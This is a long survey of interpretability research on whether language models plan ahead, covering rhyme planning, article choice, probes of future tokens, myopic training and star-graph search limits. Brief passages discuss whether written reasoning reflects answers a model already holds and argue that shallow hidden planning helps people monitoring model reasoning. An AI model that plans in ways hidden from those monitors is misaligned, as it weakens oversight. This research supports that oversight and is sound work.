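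In Gemma-3-27B, patching (replacing) the activations at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in the early layers, but this effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of the couplets. In the 13 other models, patching the line break had almost no effect, redirecting at most 7% of couplets even when applied to every layer at once. So although information about the rhyme can be read from the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, these models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they write.

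Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that copy information from the last word to the line break. Patching the top three heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of couplets. A stricter version allowed only information from the last word to pass through these five heads. This redirected 57% of couplets, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

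The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers counted only the final rhyme. The results show where Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from, but not how early the rhyme begins to influence the line, because a model could store a sound at the line break and use it only for the last word.

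Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word of the first line worked in all their models, while steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, a sparse feature for words ending in "-ight" also responds to the line break after the first line, but not to the one after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to line breaks in this way. Yet even Gemma3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. It still planned its rhymes well when the researchers blocked attention to just the last word or just the line break, and failed only when they blocked both.

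Evidence for planning is weaker in the smallest models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported replicating the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, injecting a feature for a new rhyming word worked at only one position. According to a later correction, that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and the same intervention at the line break had no effect. Because the intervention worked only so close to the output, the result is compatible with improvisation.

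*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed this up in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect on the last token, though a much smaller one, so a peak at a single position may only show where interventions have the most effect. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the model began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same.

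These tests relied on features that promote particular words, so they might have missed a plan stored in another form. To check for this, Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku result extends, since Haiku is a much larger model.

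### A word or only a sound

The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku stood for particular words, but most of the experiments on open models altered a sound shared by many words. To test whether models also plan a specific word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so changing the planned rhyme sound wouldn't favor either one. Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than the effect of steering between rhyme families. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

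Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. These features constrain how the last word sounds without determining which word it will be.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tests whether a model plans a particular word in advance. Nainani, Watts and colleagues look for a feature that promotes a future token, the target, and is active before the model writes it. They then suppress that feature. They count it as planning only if suppression changes the next token and at least one other token on the way to the target, and removes the target from the output. If the feature matters only when the model writes the target, they call it improvisation.

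They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test at any point in the line. Some features represented sounds such as "et", and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". Their working hypothesis is that the two kinds combined at the last word to produce "habit", which rhymes and is a kind of compulsion. The result comes from a single poem, and their method examines only the features that contribute most to each token, but Jacopin's later tests of the same model agree with it.

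A required sound is more like a constraint than a plan, because someone who knows that a line must end in "-ight" has not yet decided which word will end it. But if that requirement leads them to write "bathed in a golden", a property of a future word has influenced the words they are writing now. That would be lookahead in the sense used here, though much less specific than having "light" in mind from the start.

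### Planning outside verse

Grammar provides cleaner cases in which the correct choice depends on a particular later word, such as "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen had another language model describe 458 professions and objects, corrected the descriptions by hand where necessary, and then recorded which article each Qwen-3 model produced. All the models were good at "a", which is more common in English. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it correctly more than 80% of the time.

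Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting those features corrected many of the models' mistakes. Neither had much effect where the answer was "a". The planned word seems to matter mainly when it requires the less common article. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got "an" wrong. Far fewer features for the planned noun were active in those failures, so these models have a working mechanism that doesn't always activate.

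Choosing "an" before "accountant" may not show planning, because the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and only be choosing its next item. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 3". A verb and a number are much less likely to form a unit. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", while those with at least 8 billion parameters chose the verb correctly. The models mostly failed a similar test with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", because they had few features for the planned nouns.

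Maar and colleagues found that steering at the end of a question changed both the noun in the answer and the article before it in all 23 models. They measured how often these words appeared, and that frequency can shift long before a model reliably chooses the right article. In a small additional experiment, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 had been lost. The answer began "Now there", and steering towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%.

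The steering vector must have carried something about the number, rather than changing only the verb and letting the number follow from it. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt themselves and did not steer, the model never answered "1". But this question was unusually responsive to steering. Across all the test questions whose correct answer was 3, steering produced "1" only about 9% of the time.

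Computer code can require preparation over longer distances. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the program had to sort pairs of values by the second item in each. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma because it was about to specify the item to sort by, which has index 1. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the model wrote that number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the pairs incorrectly.

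Of the 60 tasks, 13 were classified as planning and 11 as improvisation, while 36 were left unclassified. In some of the unclassified tasks, suppressing a feature produced nonsense, which might mean that the plan was gone or only that the intervention had damaged the model. In others, the future token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might have been attending to it rather than planning. Some features that passed the test also seemed to represent several unrelated things. The 13 cases are probably best taken as evidence that even a small model sometimes plans a few tokens ahead, with no clear rule for when.

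### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the tests are applied to three imaginary models that write a second line in different ways.

| How the model writes the line | Does altering the end of the first line redirect the rhyme? | Do the earlier words of the second line favour the rhyme by themselves? | Does suppressing a particular future word change the words before it? |
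|---|---|---|---|
| It looks back for a rhyme when it reaches the last word | Yes | No | No |
| It lets the required sound influence the last few words | Yes | Yes | No |
| It picks the last word before starting the line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maar et al. require only a representation of some property of the future word, such as its sound, and they find planning everywhere because their models pass the tests in the first two columns. Lindsey et al. and Nainani et al. look for a particular word, as in the last column. Haiku passed that test and Gemma-2-2B failed it on the same couplet. Hanna and Ameisen would accept a planned rhyme, but they test whether the words in between make it easier to reach while the first line is still in the context. Their test is harder to pass than the one in the middle column.

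Any of the three models could store information about the rhyme at the last word, at the line break or at both. Ma and Rui define a planning site by its location and its effect on the rhyme, so a model without a site at the line break can still prepare for its rhyme, as their Qwen and Llama models may do. For the same reason, finding such a site in Gemma-3-27B doesn't prove that the model picks a word in advance.

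The open models mostly seem to fall between the first two rows of the table. They carry a sound forward and begin to use it late in the line. Haiku belongs in the last row for at least some of its poems. An open model can behave differently in another task, as Qwen-3 does when it prepares for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for tasks that are common and important in their training, and have no single mechanism for it.

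The groups agree on more than their titles suggest. None of them treats a successful probe as proof that a model uses the information the probe finds. Those that compared models of different sizes generally found stronger signs of planning in larger ones. Size isn't sufficient, though, since Llama-3.1-70B made no use of the line break. No group found a plan in verse that extended past the end of the current line.

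The way language models are trained may explain why they plan so inconsistently. When a model learns to predict existing text, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model has failed to prepare for it. A model that chooses "a" before "accountant" therefore never has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from what it has written. Maar and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions raised most of the planning scores they measured. In the programming tasks, the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which lacks this training, solved all 11 tasks that the instruction-trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the instruction-trained version had planned. The base version often still planned, sometimes towards the wrong token.

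If planning increases with size and training, it should be strongest in the leading commercial models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) turns a model's activations into written descriptions. On a simple couplet, these descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 planned in advance to end with "rabbit". Such descriptions are a form of decoding, so they need the same causal tests as a probe before they count as evidence that the model wrote the line around that word.

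## How much of the coming text and reasoning hidden states contain

When a model writes rhyming text, researchers know roughly which word to look for and when it will come. Most text has no such clue, so some researchers have asked more broadly how much of a model's upcoming text they can read from its hidden states, whatever the subject. Their answers range from the next couple of words to features of a whole response. Nearly all of this work relies on decoding, so it is evidence about decodable reach and much less about used depth.

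### Later words from a single state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the next four tokens from single hidden states of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They wanted to know whether the state at "in", which has to produce "New", also contains "York".

The simplest method was a linear probe. Another method transplanted the hidden state into a separate run of the same model, at the end of a neutral prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If that run then writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have supplied the information. The most successful version replaced the neutral prompt with ten vectors optimised to draw the information out.

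The linear probes predicted the token after next with about 25% accuracy at a middle layer, and the optimised prompt did so with more than 48% accuracy. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, reached 20.1%. The optimised prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token is easiest to read from the last layer. The prompt's accuracy was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was above 90%, and 26% where that confidence was below 30%.

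The 48% figure is generous. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours easy text. In the transplant runs they also supplied the intervening words, so when the model had to produce "City", its input already included "New York". This helps to explain why accuracy was still 46.9% for the fourth token. The linear probes were not given those words, and they beat the bigram model by only about five points.

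*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that, in late layers, the hidden state that determines the choice between "a" and "an" also contains a prediction of the word after the article. This is consistent with the "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found.

### Stored for later or useful now

Training scores a language model on one token at a time, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain anything about later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine consider two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). The first, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes something it doesn't need yet because a later forward pass will use it. The second, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to help with later ones.

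Suppose a model is writing a recipe. Representing the dish as a curry helps it predict the next word and will still help fifty tokens later, so this representation is a breadcrumb. If the model also used some of its computation to add up the cooking time, which it needs only in the last line, that would be pre-caching.

Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching because later positions read earlier states through attention. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right token less probability, and let θ_i be the model's weights as used at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to the sum of

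∇ℓ_j with respect to θ_i, for every i ≤ j

The terms with i < j change the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. Wu and colleagues remove these terms, keeping only those with i = j, and call this myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to make them more useful later. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

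They first built a task that practically demands pre-caching. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers x_1, x_2 and so on. At position n it usually has to output x_n, but with probability p it has to output

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))

The model never needs the sine of the current number at that number's own position, but computing one sine at each position and adding up ten of them later is much easier than computing all ten at once. The ordinary model computed them one at a time. A linear probe found sin(10x_n) in its activations at position n, and the probe can't have calculated the sine itself, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear relationship.

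Even when p was 1% and about 90% of the stored sines would never be needed, the ordinary model had a normalised loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26.

On real text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, at 124 million parameters, and measured the average loss per token:

| Model | Loss |
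|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions. The ordinary model's loss was 0.12 lower, so it gave the right token about 13% more probability on a geometric average. Pre-caching only slightly worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. When the researchers trained a model that read its earlier states from the ordinary model and devoted all its own computation to the next token, the loss fell by only 0.02. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions use.

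In the Pythia family, the gap grew with model size, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2 because they started from Pythia models that had already been trained normally and trained them further on 64-token passages. Some of the gap might reflect how much the larger models had to unlearn. On the other hand, 64 tokens leave little room for long preparation, and some models in the rhyme studies had 70 billion parameters.

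Other researchers have changed training in the opposite direction, rewarding models for predicting several coming tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) compares such models with ordinary ones, using linear probes for each of the next 20 tokens. The probes read later tokens more accurately from the models trained to predict several tokens, but often read the next token less accurately. One would expect this trade-off if preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one.

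A feature that doesn't help predict the next token isn't necessarily there to help predict later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives another explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature at positions where the feature is useless because it is useful at others. The paper's experiments remove this effect by using separate weights for the earlier and later parts of a text.

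The myopia gap therefore does not measure lookahead. Representing "accountant" in advance is lookahead in the sense used here, but myopic training would still reward it because it helps a model choose "an". Storing the sine of a number for later is pre-caching, but it does not represent a future word or state. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything computed in a forward pass would serve the next token. Such a model could still plan a word ahead if that improved its next prediction.

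### Features of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead, at properties of the entire response. They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small probes to predict six things:

- how long the response would be
- how many steps a maths solution would take
- which animal would appear in a story
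- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The probes did better than chance on all six properties, and generally still did when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Length and number of steps were much easier to predict for the chat models than for the base models. Within a family, the probes did better on larger models, but size didn't explain the differences between families.

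The researchers also applied two of the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy began high, dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an outline, then concentrates on local wording, and by the end has written enough text to make the outcome clear.

In a summary for lay readers, Dong and colleagues write that chatbots create "secret blueprints" before they start writing. This claim depends on their definition of planning, under which a model plans if a probe can predict a property of its response better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen object that planning means working out which steps lead to a goal, whereas a successful probe shows at most that the goal is present. In their own test with animals in stories, swapping the activations at the end of the prompt usually left the animal unchanged, which is evidence against even the goal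 being present.

They also point out that little in the stories suggests which animal will appear. In one, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but a cat or a squirrel would have fitted just as well. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the representations influence what the model writes.

Chance is also a weak baseline. One of the prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and anyone could guess that the answer will be longer than the answer to a question about a date. Similarly, a probe could predict whether the model will answer correctly by detecting how hard the question is. A fairer comparison would use a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the hidden state adds to what can be predicted from the prompt alone.

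### Information shared with the continuation

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid training a probe for a chosen property. As described earlier, they compress hidden states into a limited set of codes and count how often the codes occur together. In their study of how far ahead models plan, code A summarises the activations for the whole prompt, in every layer except the last. Code B summarises the last-layer state from which the model picks a particular later token. The mutual information between them is

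I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of examples in which codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate shares. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero. The researchers divide each result by the largest in the same experiment, which gives a score of at most 1.

The researchers trained small models on each task separately. In one task, the model continued sentences in an artificial language with a fixed grammar. The score was highest for the first token it wrote and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a small network of points, in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The score stayed high along the path. When the path had two points between start and goal, the prompt's code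 shared more information with the choice of the second point than with the choice of the first. They compare this to a person working backwards from the goal.

Each of these networks also contained two correct paths and a decoy. For the problems a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information the prompt's code shared with the correct path the model didn't write, and how much it shared with the decoy. With ordinary training, the code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy when paths had four points, and 1.45 times as much when they had six. The model had apparently distinguished the unused solution from the decoy, though much less clearly for the longer paths. Training on several future tokens raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60% to 85%, but across tasks it didn't consistently increase how far ahead the prompt's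 code held information.

The paper warns against treating the result as "an absolute planning score", partly because it depends on the compression. With 16 codes, for example, the mutual information can't exceed 4 bits, however much the original states have in common. The paper also rescales each experiment by its own maximum, so a score of 0.2 may represent more shared information in one experiment than in another.

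The tasks themselves could also explain part of the contrast between their results. A grammar allows many continuations, so a prompt may determine little about the tenth token, while a list of connections determines almost everything about the path. A score that falls quickly may therefore reflect unpredictable text as well as a model that looks only a short way ahead.

### Reading ahead in a chain of thought

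Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined models while they wrote out their reasoning. Their probe, Tele-Lens, turns a hidden state h into a prediction of the token k places ahead:

p = softmax(L · W₂ · g(W₁(h + e_k)))

The learned vector e_k sets how far ahead the probe predicts. The learned matrices W₁ and W₂ compress the state to 256 numbers and expand it again, with a simple non-linear function g in between. L is the model's own matrix for converting a state into token scores, which the researchers left unchanged. They trained similar probes to predict the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

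The study's 12 tasks ranged from commonsense quizzes to competition maths, and included three artificial problems that require many steps. It used two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning, so that its reasoning was shorter and more regular. The researchers treat the smaller model's results as an upper bound on how much planning the probes might find.

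Even in this smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy kept falling up to the eighth token, the furthest tested, and was much lower in Qwen3-32B. The exceptions were tasks such as counting digits, where the written reasoning follows a repetitive pattern and later tokens are easy to predict.

The final answers give a sharper test. In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string, working through it one digit at a time. After the 7-billion-parameter model had processed the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. The whole string is in the prompt, so a model that had kept count and looked just one digit ahead would have known the answer by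 the second-to-last digit. Qwen3-32B showed a similar jump, from 0.51 to 0.94.

In another task, the model had to decide whether a path connects two points. The answer could be read from its hidden states only after the model had written out a complete path or gone all the way round a loop.

On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the answer was partly readable within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues call this a "gist" and doubt that it comes from a precise plan. On almost every task, these early readings were less accurate than the same model's direct answers, given without written reasoning.

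The length of the reasoning was hard to predict in all but two tasks. One of the two was parity, where the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which the model can see. Predictions were poor in the task about connected points, where the length depends on the path between the points. This contrast gives some support to the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' probes predicted length partly from clues in the prompt.

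### Early guesses and late answers

The same difference between easy and hard questions appears in a much larger model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a probe could identify the eventual answer well above chance while the model was still reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy rose much more gradually.

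A likely explanation is that a state can contain an answer only once the model has computed it. For an easy question, the forward passes over the prompt may be enough to compute a rough answer before the reasoning starts. In Parity, the answer depends on a long chain of intermediate counts that the model obtains by writing them down, so there is no answer to read until the chain is complete. Dong and colleagues' success with multiple-choice answers also fits this explanation, since they used commonsense questions and their prompt for chat models asked for only one short sentence of reasoning before the answer.

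Distance in tokens is therefore a misleading measure of foresight. If a model has worked out the answer to an easy question by the end of the prompt, then writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before stating it, a probe can read the answer a thousand tokens early. Doubling the length of the reasoning would double that distance, even though the model would have worked out nothing more in advance.

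The early guesses can still be useful. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning and answer directly whenever the probe was confident about the answer within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning for 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy across all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

It is less clear how an early guess affects the reasoning that follows. The model might write its reasoning to justify an answer it already has, or it might work the problem out afresh and reach the same answer. A probe would succeed in both cases. When an answer becomes readable only late, the probe may just be detecting a token that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the signal for the final answer from the signal for imminent output. It also cites a study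 that recovered correct solutions from hidden states after the written reasoning had failed. Similarly, Leela's middle layers sometimes rank first a winning move that the network doesn't play.

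## How many steps a network can search without writing them down

A probe may find information that a network never uses. Researchers can avoid this problem with a task that requires looking a known number of steps ahead. If a model beats guessing without writing out any reasoning, it must have looked that far ahead in its activations. They then add steps until the model's accuracy falls to chance. This method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

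### Solving a star graph by hand

The hard part is designing a task that no rule of thumb can solve. Most researchers use a star graph, in which several branches of equal length run from a central point. They number the points at random, list the links in random order and choose the end of one branch as the target. The model has to name the first point after the centre on the path to the target.

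Here is a star graph with three branches of three points each:

1–9, 5–3, 8–2, 6–0, 7–5, 2–5, 4–8, 3–6, 1–7

The centre is 5 and the target is 9. The centre links to points 2, 3 and 7, and each of these has exactly one other link. Nothing about them shows which one leads to 9, and the numbers change in every new graph, so there is no pattern to remember. A model that considers only these three points will be right a third of the time.

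One solution is to follow all three branches outward and see which one ends at 9. Working backwards is easier. The target appears in only one link, which connects it to 1. The only other link from 1 goes to 7, and 7 is next to the centre, so the answer is 7. Working backwards is lookahead, because the solver uses later points on the path to choose the first step. But it isn't search in the sense used here, because the solver never compares alternatives.

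Researchers usually give the depth of a star graph as the number of points in each branch, which is three here. This slightly overstates the number of look-ups needed, because a solver that knows the branch length can stop at 7 after two.

### Why ordinary training failed

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained several kinds of network to write out the whole path from the centre to the target. The networks learned 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose a branch at random.

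This happens because of how next-token training works. When a model learns to predict the third point on a path, it is given the correct second point, so it only has to find the link that leads on from there. This shortcut works for every point except the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for the cheat, they gave the trained networks a random first point. In nearly all the graph shapes tested, the networks followed the branch from that point to its end, whether or not the target was there.

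Only the first point then rewards looking ahead, and it provides very little training signal. Tracing a path back through l links takes l correct operations in a row. If there are c possible operations at each stage, only one of the c^l combinations is right. With ten operations and five stages, that is one in 100,000. A combination with a single mistake does no better than guessing, so training can't improve the method gradually.

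When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the networks write the path backwards, starting from the target, even networks trained from scratch learned the task. The individual operations were easy to learn, but combining them without writing anything down was hard.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) got much further by changing the training problems. They used more varied graphs with one-way links, and defined a problem's lookahead as the number of steps a solver must search before the right choice is clear. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong route ends within two, the lookahead is two. Most randomly generated problems had a lookahead of only one or two, and a model trained on them did badly at a lookahead of five. The researchers then trained a six-layer transformer on problems spread evenly over all lookaheads up to 20, and it solved nearly all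 new problems at each one.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) explains why this mixture of depths helps. A short version of the method solves a shallow problem, and a slightly deeper problem needs only one more repetition of the same operation, so the model can learn in stages.

Even so, this success took 883 million training examples. A model trained on depths up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing deeper. On larger graphs, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the model bigger didn't reliably help.

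### Merging paths

A six-layer network that looks 20 steps ahead must handle more than one step per layer. It can do this by copying information between points. Suppose nine points lie in a row, from A to I. After the first layer, each point's activations include the next point, so A's include B and B's include C. In the second layer, the network copies from B to A, so A's activations include C. It does the same along the whole row, so C's include E. In the third layer, it copies from C to A, so A's activations include E, and by the same process E's include I. In the fourth layer, it copies from E to A, so A's activations include I, eight steps away. The reach doubles with each layer after the first, giving 2^(n−1) steps after n layers.

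Saparov and colleagues looked for this path merging by changing attention weights one at a time and working out what information each important weight depended on. Path merging accounted for almost all the examples they examined in their trained models, and they didn't find it in an untrained one. Many of the merges joined shorter paths than they could have, probably because the model had more layers than its training problems required. This may be why the model trained on depths up to 12 couldn't search much deeper.

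Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead. That gives 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The formula describes a network that they constructed, so it guarantees a certain reach but doesn't set a maximum. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network, which has a somewhat different design, went well beyond 9. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce a network that searches correctly, but only for two layers and with each step of the search written out.

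A network can therefore search more steps than it has layers, but the number of layers can become a limit if the design prevents merging. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that repeats the same calculation but lets information cross only one link each time. With one repetition too few, its accuracy drops to chance.

The number of steps in a problem also doesn't determine how many intermediate results a network computes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines how a model trained to reason in its hidden states solves chains of arithmetic. In three-step problems, both intermediate results appeared in those states, but in longer ones, usually only a result near the end of the chain was clearly visible.

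### What models discover by themselves

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested how deep a model can search without a helpful mixture of training problems. They trained each model on star graphs with a single depth and a single number of branches, and asked only for the first point. This setup rules out the Clever Hans cheat, but it also leaves the model no easier problems to start from.

Guessing is more successful when there are fewer branches, so they convert accuracy into a skill score. With k branches,

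skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill score of 0 means the accuracy expected from guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a score of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

They also require strong evidence that a model isn't just lucky. With ten branches, a guesser gets about 10 of 100 test graphs right. To pass, a model must get at least 26 right, which a guesser would do less than once in 100,000 attempts. They test graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and credit a model with a given depth if it passes with any of these branch counts.

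| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and OpenAI doesn't offer it to the public for GPT-5.4. The researchers turned off that model's hidden reasoning, so it had to answer directly.

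The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Then its accuracy usually either jumped to almost 100% or stayed where it was while the model memorised its training graphs. The model had eight layers, and with 16 or 32 it still didn't learn to search four steps deep. Eight layers should be more than enough to search four steps by path merging, so the model probably failed because it didn't learn the method, rather than because it had too few layers.

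The detailed results make the ceiling look less firm than it does in the table. At a depth of five, GPT-4o was almost perfect with two, three, five and ten branches but no better than chance with four. Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four and five branches. A real limit on depth shouldn't vary so irregularly with the number of branches, so luck in individual training runs may have played a part. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs for each configuration. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis accept that more data might raise the ceiling but doubt that data alone would remove it.

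The result also depends on how strict the test is. At a depth of six, without examples, GPT-5.4 solved 25 of 100 graphs with ten branches, one fewer than it needed to pass. Its scores across all five numbers of branches work out to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. That difference is very unlikely to be luck, and the model would have passed at six steps if the test had combined the results.

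### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Fine-tuned models could carry out a strategy on deeper graphs than those they could learn it from. None of them beat chance when trained on six-step graphs, but Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step graphs, beat chance on graphs of up to eight steps. The paper's abstract gives eight steps as the limit for this kind of generalisation, though its text implies nine for GPT-4o.

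Their mistakes on deeper graphs support this. The models often named a point on the correct branch that was too far out, like answering 1 instead of 7 in the example above. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently started from the target and stopped too soon. The skill score counts these answers as wrong, so a model that completes most of the steps can score worse than one that guesses.

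Writing out the reasoning removes the obstacle almost entirely. When the researchers trained language models to write the path from the target back to the first point, the models solved 20-step graphs after about 20 training updates. After writing each point, they had to look up only one link to find the next.

The researchers then trained the small transformer to write the path and gradually removed the written points, so it had to trace more of the path internally. With two branches, it learned to trace six steps, twice as many as it had learned without this training. With three or more branches, it still learned to trace only three steps.

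Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that a low limit on planning depth helps people who monitor what models write, because a model that can't plan deeply in its activations has to write complex plans down. That argument is strongest if models have to discover deep strategies from deep problems alone. But ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems, so it may be closer to Saparov and colleagues' mixture than to graphs of a single depth.

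### Training for deeper lookahead

Several training methods help networks learn strategies that ordinary next-token training misses. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On star graphs with two branches, models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. After training, the model still wrote one token at a time, so it had learned to look further ahead within a single forward pass.

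They explain the improvement with the smallest case, a path of three points. When the model is about to write the middle point, the token after next is the target. The extra prediction therefore rewards the first layer for fetching the target, and the second layer only has to find the point that links to it. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward the first layer for fetching the target.

The benefit extends beyond star graphs. In 3-SAT, where a model has to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. In Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

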